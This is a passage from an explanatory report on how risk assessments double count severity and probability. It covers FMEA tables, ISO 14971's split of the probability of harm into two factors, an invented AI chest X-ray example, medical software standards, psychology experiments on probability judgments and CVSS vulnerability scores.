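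The 2019 joint handbook introduced new tables for all three ratings and replaced the RPN with an "action priority" method (AIAG, 2019). The team looks up its combination of ratings in a table, instead of multiplying them, to get a high, medium or low priority. According to Quality Digest, the table gives the most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. SAE International (2021), an engineering society, introduced the same method in its own FMEA standard.

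The table works like the military matrix with a third axis. It needs no arithmetic, and its designers could decide how urgent each combination is. The handbook also specifies more closely whose harm counts. According to VDA QMC's *AIAG and VDA-FMEA-Handbook* (2023), a brochure from the German association's quality centre, the severity rating for a production process covers effects on the manufacturer's own plant, the customer's plant and the end user, where these are known.

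A priority table doesn't prevent double counting, though. Severity carries the most weight in the table, so wrongly lowering it from 10 to 5 may distort the result more than it did under the RPN. The older rule for severities of 9 and 10 has the same weakness, because it doesn't apply to the brake hose once someone has lowered its severity to 5.

Both versions can also pair mismatched ratings, because occurrence is rated for the cause and severity for the effect. A loose fitting can make a hose burst and lead to a crash, but neither step is certain. The detection rating covers only the chance that a check catches the fault, and none of the three ratings clearly captures the chance that an undetected fault hurts someone.

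### Two probabilities for medical devices

The international standard for medical device risk, ISO 14971, deals with that missing step. Its companion, ISO/TR 24971, explains how to apply it, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Medical Devices — Guidance on the Application of ISO 14971* (2023) reproduces the companion's text unchanged. The guidance says that manufacturers should analyse probability and severity separately, and that their severity levels should not include "any element of probability".

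The guidance allows manufacturers to split the probability of harm in two:

P = P1 × P2

P1 is the probability of a hazardous situation, in which someone is exposed to the hazard. P2 is the probability that the hazardous situation leads to harm. One hazardous situation can cause several kinds of harm, and each has its own P2.

The main example is an electrical device with a damaged wire under its cover. For a user to be exposed to the 220-volt supply, the insulation has to crack (probability 0.01) and fall off (0.1), and the user has to switch the device on (0.1) and remove the cover (0.1). Multiplying these gives a P1 of one in 100,000. The user may then touch the wire or may not:

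| Harm | P2 | P1 × P2 | Level on the guidance's sample scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discomfort | 0.1 | 1 in 1 million | Remote |
| Burn | 0.01 | 1 in 10 million | Improbable |
| Death | 0.001 | 1 in 100 million | Improbable |

An assessor who paired death with P1 alone would rate its probability Occasional, two levels too high. Giving each harm its own P2 makes this mistake easier to spot. The outcomes in the table still overlap, because everyone who touches the wire feels discomfort, so the figure of 0.1 for discomfort includes the people who suffer burns or die. Anyone adding up expected losses would first have to separate the three outcomes, as de Moivre did with his overlapping prizes.

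The split also shows which quantity each safeguard affects, and only that quantity should change. An automatic cut-off valve lowers P1 by preventing the hazardous situation. An alarm lowers P2 by giving the user a chance to react before any harm occurs. Running a device at less than 42 volts makes a shock less harmful, so the guidance counts this as a reduction in severity.

When a manufacturer can estimate only one of the two probabilities, the Bureau of Indian Standards text suggests setting the other to 1, the most cautious value. This works well at the extremes. If P1 is one in a billion, for example, the risk may be negligible even if every hazardous situation leads to harm. Between the extremes, the assumption can make a modest risk look serious, and the manufacturer learns little about its true size.

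### An AI tool that misses a tumour

An AI diagnostic tool shows how the two probabilities work when there is no broken part. Suppose that a tool examines chest X-rays and marks those that may show a tumour, and that a radiologist then looks at every image. All figures here are invented. One X-ray in 200 shows a tumour, the tool misses one tumour in ten, and the radiologist overlooks four in ten of the tumours that the tool has missed. The hazardous situation is that a patient with a visible tumour goes home with an all-clear:

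P1 = 0.005 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.0002

In 500,000 X-rays there would be 2,500 tumours, of which the tool would miss 250 and the radiologists would then overlook 100. What happens to those 100 patients varies. Some return soon for another reason and lose little, while others lose the chance of a cure. The table uses the guidance's severity levels and counts each patient once, under the worst harm that results from the delay:

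| Harm from the delay | Severity | P2 | P1 × P2 | Probability level | Cases per 500,000 X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inconvenience | Negligible | 0.60 | 0.00012 | Probable | 60 |
| More extensive surgery | Serious | 0.26 | 0.000052 | Occasional | 26 |
| Permanent loss of lung function | Critical | 0.10 | 0.00002 | Occasional | 10 |
| Death | Catastrophic | 0.04 | 0.000008 | Remote | 4 |

The tool therefore has four points on the risk matrix. If the manufacturer plots only one point, pairing death with P1, the matrix implies 100 deaths instead of four. If the manufacturer instead lowers the severity of death to Serious because only 4% of the missed patients die, and then uses the probability of 0.000008, it counts the 4% twice.

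The radiologist's check is just as easy to count twice. Someone might lower the severity because "a doctor checks every image", but the factor of 0.4 already covers that check, as the detection rating would in an FMEA.

The manufacturer could also define the hazardous situation as the tool's failure to mark a tumour. This would move the radiologist's 0.4 from P1 to P2 and leave P1 × P2 unchanged. But if two departments use different definitions, they can count the 0.4 twice. If one supplies a P1 of 0.0002, which already includes the 0.4, and the other supplies a P2 for death of 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.016, the result is 0.0000032, less than half the correct figure.

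The factor of 0.4 is another source of error. The guidance describes P1 as a product of the probabilities of *independent* events, but the tool's mistakes and the radiologist's are probably related. A faint tumour is hard for both to detect, and a radiologist who trusts the tool may look less carefully at an unmarked image. If radiologists working alone overlook only one tumour in ten, a manufacturer might use 0.1 instead of 0.4 and predict 25 missed patients instead of 100. The correct figure is the radiologist's miss rate on images where the tool has already missed a tumour, and testing the tool alone can't measure it.

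### Software that developers assume will fail

Even the first of these error rates is hard to obtain for ordinary medical software, as the US military standard also recognises. ISO's guidance notes that experts have no agreed method for estimating how often programming mistakes cause failures. *Guidance on the application of ISO 14971 to medical device software*, from the British standards body BSI, therefore advises teams to look for dangerous faults instead of estimating their probability, and in most cases to evaluate the resulting risks by severity alone.

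IEC 62304, the international standard for developing medical software, builds this idea into its safety classes. According to *IEC 62304*, a guide from the software testing toolmaker LDRA, class A means no injury is possible, class B means injury is possible but not serious injury, and class C means death or serious injury is possible. The standard requires more work from developers for higher classes. When developers choose a class, they must assume that the probability of a software failure is 1.

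This assumption is sensible for that purpose because the class determines how carefully the developers have to work to prevent failures. If they could argue for a low class because their software will rarely fail, they would be taking credit for careful work before doing it, and could then skip some of that work.

The assumption covers only the software failure. A technical briefing from LDRA shows the decision tree in the 2015 amendment, which starts from class C. Developers then determine whether a failure can create a hazardous situation. If it can, they consider safeguards outside the software, such as a hardware limit on the dose a pump can deliver. These safeguards can reduce the remaining risk, so probability still affects the classification.

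Confusion arises when people carry the assumption that a malfunction is 100% probable over into the risk matrix. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical device manufacturers, blames the wording of the 2006 edition, which did not make it clear enough that the assumption was only for classification. Its example is a program that displays the wrong medication. If the program does so practically every time, the probability that a patient comes to harm depends only on whether someone notices and how well the patient tolerates the drug. The institute puts that probability between 1% and just under 100%. On ISO's sample scale, anything above 0.1% is Frequent, so every harm would fall in the top probability level and the matrix would distinguish risks only by severity.

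In the X-ray example, the assumption would replace the tool's miss rate of 0.1 with 1. If the other figures stayed the same, every probability would be ten times higher and every harm would move up one level, with death going from Remote to Occasional. The real increase would be smaller, because radiologists would notice many of the easier tumours. The order of the four harms wouldn't change. But a tool that misses 1% of tumours would have the same rating as one that misses 30%, so lowering the miss rate wouldn't improve the rating.

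The 2015 amendment explicitly limits the assumption to classification, and the Johner Institute recommends realistic estimates for everything else. One of its methods works backwards from the harm. If the X-ray manufacturer accepts at most one death per million X-rays, and the other factors multiply to 0.005 × 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.00008, the tool may miss at most 0.000001 / 0.00008 = 1.25% of tumours. A 10% miss rate is eight times too high, unless the manufacturer can reduce one of the other factors.

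The institute also suggests that developers who follow good practice and test nearly all their code can assume a failure probability of at most 1% per use. That may be reasonable for conventional software, where a failure means the code does something its developers didn't intend. It doesn't apply to machine learning, because a program that learns patterns from examples can pass every test of its code and still miss one tumour in ten.

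According to IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026), the current proposal for the standard's next edition has only two levels, one that essentially replaces class A and one that covers classes B and C. The Johner Institute expects no final draft before 2028. It also found probability in two places in an older draft of the decision tree, which asked whether a hazardous situation "can" lead to "unacceptable risk". Risk already includes probability, and "can" may bring it in again, because it could mean either that any conceivable path to an unacceptable risk is enough or that the path has to be reasonably likely.

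Under the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023), a manufacturer should submit more detailed documentation if a software failure could create a "probable" risk of death or serious injury. The FDA explains in a footnote that "probable" excludes only purely hypothetical risks. The manufacturer also has to make this judgment before considering any safeguards, so it can't use safeguards to argue for less documentation.

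### Guidance for machine learning

Machine learning changes the problem because developers can measure some error rates but can't rely on them to stay the same. The first widely used guidance was TIR34971, a report that the American medical device association AAMI (2023) published jointly with BSI, based on a version from the year before. An international successor, ISO/TS 24971-2, followed in June 2026. It keeps the process of ISO 14971 and adds points to consider at each step.

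CEN's final draft, *Medical devices* (2026), advises manufacturers to estimate a risk from severity alone if they can't estimate the probability of harm, and notes that they may be unable to do so for some machine-learning risks. Relying on severity alone should be a last resort for a tool like the one in the example, because developers can measure its miss rate on X-rays with known diagnoses. It is more appropriate when test results are little help, such as when a hospital uses the tool on patients very different from those in the test.

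The guidance also explains why a measured error rate may be wrong for a given patient. A model may perform worse for groups that its training data represented poorly. If the X-ray tool misses 10% of tumours overall but 30% in one group, every probability in the table is three times as high for that group, assuming the other factors are equal, and death moves from Remote to Occasional. A missed tumour is no more severe for these patients, so the difference belongs entirely in P1. To check for such bias, the draft suggests changing the age or gender in a patient's record and seeing whether the diagnosis changes.

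Performance can also get worse over time. An earlier draft, ISO's *Medical devices*, describes "drift" as slow, unintended change in a device's performance. For example, a hospital might buy a new scanner whose images differ slightly from the model's training images. Manufacturers therefore have to consider whether to monitor the device after release, and if safety depends on retraining the model, their plan should say what would trigger retraining. A probability level in the risk file is then valid only as long as the monitoring supports it.

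The CEN draft also tells manufacturers to consider failures that happen "silently", without any message to the user. An FMEA team would give such a failure a detection rating near 10. Under ISO 14971, a silent failure raises the probability of harm because nobody has a reason to step in. The earlier ISO draft similarly notes that when a device does more on its own, users may be less aware of what is happening and less able to intervene. In the example, removing the radiologist would raise the factor of 0.4 to 1 and leave the severities unchanged.

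The 32-page published document (ISO, 2026) leaves most of the numerical work to manufacturers. *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), a review by the certification and consulting organisation NSF, praises the document's table of hazards, which covers problems such as poor data and users trusting the device too much. But NSF found that the document rarely explains how to measure these problems. For instance, it mentions sample sizes and thresholds for drift without developing either.

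A test sample can be too small to determine the probability rating. If the manufacturer tested the X-ray tool on 100 images with tumours and it missed ten, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 18%, which puts the probability of death between roughly 4 and 14 in a million. The boundary between Remote and Occasional is 10 in a million, so either level could be right.

The document excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI, although the scope of the August 2025 draft did not exclude them. NSF considers the boundary hard to apply, because these systems are also machine-learning models and some devices use a language model only to sort cases into fixed categories. Manufacturers of such devices have to decide whether the guidance applies and justify their decision. Developers can use the usual methods to measure the error rate of a language model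 that sorts X-ray reports into "urgent" and "not urgent". For a chatbot that answers patients' questions, they would first have to decide which of its countless possible answers count as failures and estimate how often each kind leads to harm.

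## Experiments on how people mix severity and probability

Without good data on how often a chatbot's answers lead to harm, someone has to judge the probability, and most standards tell that person to rate severity separately. Psychologists have tested whether people can keep the two apart, and have mostly found that people rate a harm as more likely because it is severe. This is the reverse of the error in the earlier examples, where a harm was rated as less severe because it was unlikely.

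### The same phrase, different numbers

Many assessors express likelihood in words, which are vague. Weber (1994), in *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights*, reports that people take "likely" to mean anything from 50% to 99%, and most often about 80%. The number also depends on the event's base rate, which is how common it is in general. People take "likely" to mean a higher probability for rain in London than in Cairo.

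Weber and Hilton (1990), in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words*, tested whether severity also affects how people interpret probability words. Most of their participants gave a higher number for a "slight chance" of gastric disturbances than for a "slight chance" of skin cancer. This could reflect base rates, since gastric disturbances are far more common. But participants who thought they were equally likely to get either condition gave the higher number for skin cancer. Weber and Hilton also found strong effects of context that neither base rate nor severity explained.

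Because severe events tend to be rarer than mild ones, base rates can hide the effect of severity or reverse it. This may be why Fischer and Jungermann (1996) found that people assigned lower probabilities to a phrase when it referred to a more severe event. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how language models express doubt, lists three studies that controlled for base rates, including Weber and Hilton's and one by Harris and Corner (2011). In all three, people took the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the outcome was worse.

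### Tact or doubt

*Tactful or Doubtful?* (Bonnefon and Villejoubert, 2006) offers a social explanation. People use words like "possibly" to soften bad news as well as to express doubt. The worse the news, the more likely a listener is to assume that the speaker is being tactful and that the true probability is high.

They asked 810 adults in France to imagine their family doctor saying that they would "possibly" develop insomnia and, separately, deafness. The two conditions were about equally common in France. Participants rated how well each probability from 10% to 100% matched what the doctor thought, then said whether the doctor was unsure or was trying to be tactful. Only 17% thought the doctor was being tactful about insomnia, compared with 60% for deafness. The table shows the average probability that participants considered the best match:

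| How participants understood "possibly" | Insomnia | Deafness |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor is unsure | 57% | 55% |
| The doctor is being tactful | 71% | 74% |
| All participants | 59% | 67% |

The overall gap of eight points is small compared with the spread of the answers, and it comes almost entirely from the larger number of people who thought the doctor was being tactful in the message about deafness. If only 17% had thought so, the average for deafness would have been about 58%. The 295 participants who thought the doctor was unsure in both cases gave almost the same number for each.

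This is good evidence that tact plays a part, but participants sorted themselves into these groups, and they explained the doctor's motive only after giving their numbers. Some may have picked a motive to fit their number. The sample also excluded 131 people who considered insomnia the worse news.

The same ambiguity can arise in a company. When an engineer tells a manager that a product could "possibly" injure a child, the engineer may be unsure or may be softening a warning. The manager has to turn the word into a rating without knowing which.

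### The cost of guessing too low

Weber explains the effect of severity by the unequal harm that different mistakes cause. Someone who underestimates their risk of skin cancer may miss check-ups that would have saved their life, while someone who overestimates it may only have a few unnecessary check-ups. When people are unsure of a number, they lean towards the less harmful mistake.

People do the same with quantities other than probability. Birnbaum and Stegner asked participants to estimate a used car's true value from several opinions. Participants acting for the buyer gave more weight to low estimates, and those acting for the seller to high ones. Weber illustrates this with a car that a mechanic values at $2,300 and an uncle at $1,800. Giving the mechanic's opinion 70% of the weight produces an estimate of $2,150. If a buyer shifts 25 percentage points to the lower figure, the estimate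 falls to $2,025, and if a seller shifts them to the higher figure, it rises to $2,275. A company estimating how much damage its own product could do has a similar reason to favour low figures, so severity ratings can be biased in this way too.

Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Estimating the probability of negative events*, avoided the ambiguity of words by using pictures. Participants saw a plan of an orchard in which 2,236 coloured cells represented apple trees. They estimated the chance that an apple picked at random by a farmer's daughter would come from a yellow tree. One group read that apples from yellow trees were sour, and the other that they were fatally poisonous. Both groups saw the same three pictures, in which under 5%, half or over 90% of the trees were yellow.

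The group that read about poison gave higher estimates, and the result held in two larger repetitions. The reported statistics imply an average gap of about five percentage points in the first experiment, which had 73 participants after exclusions, and about three points in each repetition. Base rates can't explain the gap, because both groups could see the true proportion on the screen. Politeness can't explain it either, because nobody in the story was breaking bad news.

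If participants thought the farmer could still protect his daughter, an underestimate would seem more harmful than an overestimate, and that would explain the gap. Harris and colleagues tested this with 192 participants, who all read the poison story. Some read that the farmer was deciding whether to put up an electric fence and wanted their estimate, and others read that there was nothing more he could do. The group that read about the fence gave estimates about three points higher on average.

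In another experiment, participants estimated the chance that debris from air force training flights would fall on land instead of in a river. The land was either a crowded town or a wasteland. Severity raised the estimates when the air force was still considering the site, but not when it had no alternative. This result is weaker evidence because the overall analysis found no statistically significant interaction between severity and control. Harris had also found no effect of severity in two experiments about a bomber that was running out of fuel, where nobody in the story could prevent the outcome.

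Tact and the unequal consequences of different errors could both influence people's estimates, in different situations. Risk assessors are usually closer to the farmer's position than to the patient's, since their ratings are meant to guide a decision. But severity already has its own axis, so an assessor who also raises the probability because the harm is severe counts severity twice.

### How the error changes a ranking

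Suppose an assessor estimates the probability of a minor harm correctly but adds three percentage points to the probability of a more serious one, about the size of the gap in the orchard repetitions. The other figures are invented:

| | True probability | Cost | Correct expected loss | Rated probability | Expected loss as rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm A | 0.12 | €100,000 | €12,000 | 0.12 | €12,000 |
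| Harm B | 0.02 | €500,000 | €10,000 | 0.05 | €25,000 |

Harm B should rank just below A, but the assessor's figures make it look twice as large as A. For a common harm with a probability of 0.50, adding the same three percentage points would raise the expected loss by only 6%, whereas here it multiplies the loss by 2.5. The orchard pictures didn't include probabilities far below 1%, so they don't show how much people would add to a one-in-a-million risk.

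The error can also change a matrix rating. In the US military standard, the risk rating for a Critical harm rises from Medium to Serious if an assessor rates its probability as Occasional instead of Remote.

An assessor could make this error and also lower the severity because the harm is unlikely. The two errors work in opposite directions but would cancel out only by chance. If the assessor multiplied B's cost by its true probability of 0.02 and entered the resulting €10,000 as its severity, the inflated probability of 0.05 would give an expected loss of €500, one-twentieth of the correct figure.

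### What people understand when they read a matrix

People who use a matrix can misread it even if both ratings are correct. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised online experiments with 1,426 and 1,273 people in the UK. Participants compared hypothetical flood risks on scales modelled on the UK's National Risk Register. The likelihood scale had five bands, from below 0.2% to above 25%, with each boundary five times the one before. The impact scale had five levels, from "limited" to "catastrophic".

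The first experiment compared a standard matrix, a matrix with square cells, a "logarithmic" matrix whose cells grew larger towards the high end of each axis, and a short text. Most participants could find basic information, such as a risk's likelihood, and average scores on these questions ranged from 6.5 to 6.8 out of 8 across the four formats. They did much worse on the 18 questions that asked them to compare risks or the effects of safety measures. The average score on these was 7.6 with the standard matrix, 7.2 with square cells, 7.8 with the logarithmic matrix and 7.2 with the text. Only the logarithmic matrix did significantly better than the text, and the difference was small.

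In the second experiment, Sutherland and colleagues also varied the labels. Half the participants saw levels numbered 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the other half saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. Everyone read that each level was five times as great as the one below, but the average comparison score was 7.6 with the labels 1 to 5 and 10.4 with the larger labels. On this scale, a reduction from the fourth level to the third is 25 times as large as one from the second to the first, but the labels 1 to 5 make the two reductions look equal.

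The larger labels made it easier to answer questions about how many times more likely one risk was than another, but the improvement remained when the researchers left those questions out. One text version with the larger labels scored 10.9, close to the best matrix's 11.1, so the labels seem to have mattered more than the picture. Putting explanations on the axes instead of in a separate key made no clear difference overall, although it appeared to help with matrices and make the text harder to use.

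Even with the best design, participants got about seven of 18 questions wrong. They were members of the public who saw only one or two risks at a time, and most had little or no experience with matrices. Trained assessors may do better, but they may also find it harder to get used to unfamiliar labels.

Sutherland and colleagues also asked participants whether a city should pay to reduce a flood's likelihood or its impact by one level, when both cost the same. In the first experiment, they chose impact about 55% of the time, and the shape of the matrix made no difference. If every level on both axes is five times the one below, either choice reduces the expected loss by the same proportion. People may reasonably prefer a smaller flood because they care more about avoiding the worst outcomes. Their preference shows that they don't treat two risks with the same product of severity and probability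 as interchangeable, as Kaplan and Garrick argued when they objected to expected loss.

### Ratings of AI risks

Studies of AI risk have begun to collect similar judgments, but usually ask a different question. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) describes a survey with 24 scenarios about an imaginary AI tool. Some participants read only how people would use the tool, while others also read about a failure. Each participant described a possible consequence and rated how likely it was. Tying the likelihood to a specific harm helps prevent pairing errors. But participants could think of very different consequences, so their average likelihood rating does not measure the probability of any one harm. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts instead divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity.

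Language models, which organisations may also use to rate risks or summarise other people's ratings, have a related weakness. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models turned probability words into numbers in much the same way as people do. However, the models' prior beliefs about a statement biased the numbers much more than people's prior beliefs did. This bias resembles the effect of base rates in human studies. To test separately whether models also give higher numbers for worse outcomes, a researcher could change only the severity, as in the orchard experiments.

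Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, try to prevent double counting by replacing broad judgments with 64 observable factors. Assessors consider some factors only for likelihood and others only for impact. For example, "system complexity" could affect both, so the framework replaces it with the model's complexity, which counts towards likelihood, and the system's autonomy, which counts towards impact. As a rule of thumb, a rating starts at 1 and rises by one point for each relevant factor, up to 5.

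Separate lists make it harder to count the same fact twice, but each factor still has to be on the right list. Murphy and Matthews count autonomy towards impact because a system can do more damage when no human oversees it. Autonomy does affect impact if a person would limit the damage after a failure. But if the person would catch the error before it hurt anyone, as the radiologist does in the X-ray example, autonomy affects the probability of harm.

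They accept that some overlap will remain and argue that it matters little because their scoring adds up factors. But their suggested formula then multiplies the ratings:

risk score = likelihood × impact × (1 − control effectiveness / 5)

Suppose likelihood and impact are both rated 3, and an assessor finds another factor that should raise only likelihood, to 4. Leaving aside controls, the score should rise from 9 to 12, but if the assessor also raises impact to 4 because of that factor, the score rises to 16. Assessors can also count controls twice. If likelihood and impact are both 4 and control effectiveness is 3, which multiplies the score by 0.4, the score is 6.4. If the assessor has already lowered likelihood to 2 because of the same controls, the score is 3.2. Murphy and Matthews say that organisations still need to test whether the framework improves assessments in practice.

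### Which remedies have evidence

The best-tested remedy is to label the scales with numbers that show the real distances between levels. Sutherland and colleagues' experiment supports this for people reading a matrix, but it didn't test whether the labels help assessors choose the right ratings. Giving probabilities as numbers also avoids confusion about whether a probability phrase expresses tact or doubt. Bonnefon and Villejoubert recommend making sure that speaker and listener understand a phrase the same way, but they didn't test a method for doing so.

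Context can still influence people's judgments of probability when the probabilities are expressed as numbers. *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* describes an experiment from Windschitl and Weber's *The Interpretation of "Likely" Depends on the Context, but "70%" Is 70%-Right?* (1999). Participants read that a traveller had a 30% chance of catching mild malaria in either Calcutta or Honolulu, then described the chance on a verbal scale. In experiments of this kind, people's sense of certainty changed with the context even though the number was the same. Severity also influenced the orchard participants' estimates, which they gave as percentages.

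The orchard experiments suggest separating the probability estimate from the decision that depends on it. An organisation could have one person estimate the probability without knowing how severe the harm is or what action the rating would trigger, while someone else rates the severity. This might also reduce the bias that the UK Ministry of Defence associates with experts who know the matrix in advance. However, neither the orchard experiments nor Sutherland and colleagues' study compared separate raters with a single rater. Murphy and Matthews suggest dividing the work among security, data and legal teams, but each team would still assess both likelihood and impact for its own area.

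These experiments also did not test whether rating severity and probability at different times helps keep them separate. A delay might stop an assessor from adjusting one rating to fit the other, but an assessor who knows that a failure could kill someone will probably still remember that when rating probability a week later.

Separate raters would work best for the early steps in a chain of events. An engineer can estimate how often a tool misses a tumour without knowing what happens to the patients. But whoever estimates the probability that a missed tumour leads to death has to know that the harm is death, so the severity can't be hidden at that step.

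## Severity scores for software and AI vulnerabilities

In computer security, the supplier of a program usually rates how severe a flaw is, and each organisation that runs the program judges how likely an attack is. This separation prevents double counting only if the supplier's rating leaves out likelihood. But the most common severity score for software includes how easy a flaw is to attack, and a newer score for AI agents also includes evidence of attacks and the strength of the defences.

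### What the base score contains

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which dates from 2004, scores each vulnerability from 0 to 10. Scores of 9.0 or more are Critical, 7.0 to 8.9 High, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, and 0.1 to 3.9 Low. FIRST, a US-based non-profit organisation that supports security response teams, maintains the system. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* calls it the de facto standard and notes that most providers use the "base score", which leaves out current threats and local defences.

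FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) states in a section heading that the base score "Measures Severity, not Risk". FIRST (2019) made the same point about version 3.1, after concerns that people were using the base score where they needed a full risk assessment. IBM's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS)* and Cisco's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Q & A* still describe the system as a rating of "severity and risk". The payment card industry uses the score as a pass-fail test, requiring merchants to show that none of their systems has a vulnerability with a score of 4.0 or more.

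The base score combines two groups of ratings. Impact covers the loss of confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A), meaning that an attacker can read data, change it or stop the system from working. Exploitability covers how close the attacker has to be (AV), how complex the attack is (AC), what access rights it requires (PR) and whether another person has to do something (UI). The *CVSS v3.1 Risk Calculator*, an online tool, uses these formulas for an attack that stays within one security boundary:

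impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

The base score is the sum of the two, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10. A high loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability counts as 0.56. If all three losses are high, the impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) = 5.87, the maximum for this formula. The following flaws all have that impact and are equally easy to attack in every respect except how close the attacker has to be:

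| Where the attacker has to be | Impact | Exploitability | Base score | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere on the internet | 5.87 | 3.89 | 9.8 | Critical |
| On the same local network | 5.87 | 2.84 | 8.8 | High |
| Already able to use the system | 5.87 | 2.52 | 8.4 | High |
| Physically at the device | 5.87 | 0.91 | 6.8 | Medium |

A successful attacker can do the same damage in every case, but the score falls from 9.8 to 6.8. Version 4.0 calculates the score differently but still combines impact with exploitability.

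### The base score as a severity axis

Suppose an organisation uses the four CVSS levels as the severity categories of the US military matrix, with Critical at the top. It rates the probability of an attack through the physical-access flaw as Remote, because few people can reach the device. A complete takeover belongs in the top severity category, which would make the risk Serious, but the base score puts it two categories lower, so the risk comes out as Medium. The need for physical access has been double counted, because it lowered both the severity and the probability ratings.

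The error can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a clinic has a check-in terminal in its waiting room (the costs and probabilities in this example are invented). Flaw A gives full control to anyone who can touch the terminal. Flaw B lets an attacker on the internet read confidential data but not change it or stop the system.

| | Cost of a successful attack | Probability per year | Expected loss | Base score | Base score × probability |
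|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw A | €100,000 | 0.10 | €10,000 | 6.8 | 0.68 |
| Flaw B | €60,000 | 0.10 | €6,000 | 7.5 | 0.75 |

Flaw A is the greater risk, but the base score puts B first. The clinic's probability for A already reflects the need for an attacker to reach the terminal, which is easy in a waiting room. Using only the impact part of the score, 5.87 for A and 3.60 for B, would put A first. The impact ratings are usually available, because FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to include the "vector string", a code that lists every rating behind the score.

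### Which outcome the impact describes

Analysts rating impact must decide how severe an outcome to assume, as they must when choosing the worst credible outcome in the military standard. FIRST tells them to rate a reasonable final impact that they are confident an attacker can achieve. In one example, a web server reveals the administrator's password to anyone who requests it. Analysts should count only the loss of confidentiality, which gives a score of 7.5, because they don't know whether the attacker has anywhere to use the password. If they assumed that the attacker could log in and take over, the score would be 9.8.

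Some attacks combine several flaws. In an example from FIRST, one flaw gives an outsider a limited foothold if a user takes some action, and another lets someone with a foothold take full control. Under the formulas above, they score 6.3 and 7.8. FIRST allows analysts to score the combination using the exploitability of the first flaw and the impact of the second, which gives 8.8. This is reasonable if the takeover works reliably once the attacker is inside. If it worked only one time in ten, the combined score would contain a pairing error, because it would pair the severity of the takeover with the ease of getting a foothold.

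Even a correct impact rating describes effects on a computer system, which may be several steps away from harm to people. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) lists the number of customers affected, financial losses and threats to life among the factors outside its scope. However, version 4.0 lets organisations record a safety impact if they can predict that an attack may cause major injuries or worse. They can also state how much a computer system matters to them. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* gives the example of a screen that displays a cafeteria menu. The data is public, and if the screen fails, employees can ask the staff what is for lunch. Lowering the score for this screen is a legitimate severity adjustment because a successful attack would do little damage.

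### Ease of attack as a fixed property

FIRST includes exploitability in severity because it considers exploitability an intrinsic property of the flaw, constant over time and across users. For example, a flaw that requires physical access today will still require it next year. NIST's *CVSS Tutorial*, written for an older version, calls the base ratings "intrinsic and immutable". FIRST also tells analysts to assume that the attacker knows the system well, so the score doesn't depend on who has heard of the flaw. On this view, an organisation can add its own forecast of attacks without double counting, because exploitability isn't such a forecast.

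The base score doesn't forecast attacks. Two flaws with a score of 9.8 can have very different chances of attack if one is in a popular web server and the other is in a program that hardly anyone uses. But exploitability still affects probability, even though it is a fixed property of the flaw. Similarly, a die with two sixes always has a one-in-three chance of landing on a six, and that chance doesn't affect how much a player loses when it does. Once an attack has succeeded, the damage is the same whether the attacker used the internet or a cable plugged into the device.

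FIRST's own reasons for the ratings also refer to probability. It rates flaws as more severe if attackers can exploit them over a network, because more people could attack them. Version 4.0 has a separate rating for attacks that depend on conditions such as timing, and FIRST explains that such an attack may succeed only occasionally. The number of possible attackers and how often an attack succeeds both affect the chance of harm, so exploitability isn't severity as most risk matrices define it.

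The double counting is usually milder than in the p²s formula. Under the formulas above, a flaw with maximum impact scores at least 6.0 in version 3.1, however difficult the attack. Low exploitability therefore reduces the score by less than half, whereas the p²s error has no such limit. But a matrix uses only the severity level, and even this smaller reduction can move a flaw from Critical to Medium.

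### Adding threats and defences

FIRST encourages organisations to adjust the base score for current threats and their own defences. Its implementation guide describes this as moving from worst-case severity to "a risk estimate". The guide follows one flaw that gives an attacker complete control of a network device:

| What the organisation takes into account | Score | Damage if an attack succeeds |
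|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base score) | 9.3 | Complete control |
| A firewall | 8.7 | Complete control |
| A firewall and a system that blocks known attacks | 7.7 | Complete control |
| Also limits on who has access, and checks on documents | 5.4 | Complete control |
| The same defences, and no reported exploit | 2.0 | Complete control |
| The same defences, and measures that limit the damage | 1.0 | Limited |

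The first five rows differ only in how likely an attack is to happen or succeed. In the last row, attackers may already have an exploit, but the score is lower because the attack does less damage. Someone who sees only a 2.0 and a 1.0 can't tell that one is a complete takeover and the other a limited loss. FIRST recommends labels that show what a score includes, such as CVSS-B for the base ratings alone and CVSS-BTE for base ratings plus threats and the local environment.

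The threat adjustment depends on "exploit maturity", which FIRST says "measures the likelihood of the vulnerability being attacked". Its three levels cover flaws that attackers already target or can exploit with ready-made tools, flaws with only a published demonstration, and flaws with no reported exploit. The base score assumes the highest level, although FIRST estimates that only 3% to 5% of catalogued vulnerabilities have known exploits. This assumption keeps evidence about attacks out of the base score, and it resembles the medical software rule that developers must assume their software will fail. A CVSS-BTE score includes that evidence, so using the score as the severity rating in a matrix that also has a likelihood axis counts the evidence twice.

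An adjusted score can still be a good way to decide what to repair first. It works as the final result of a risk assessment but not as an input to one. Kaspersky's *All about CVSS* notes that the designers of version 4.0 wanted to help businesses judge how vulnerabilities affect risk, but that CVSS is still not a risk metric. For instance, the score doesn't include how much money an attack would cost.

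### A separate prediction of attacks

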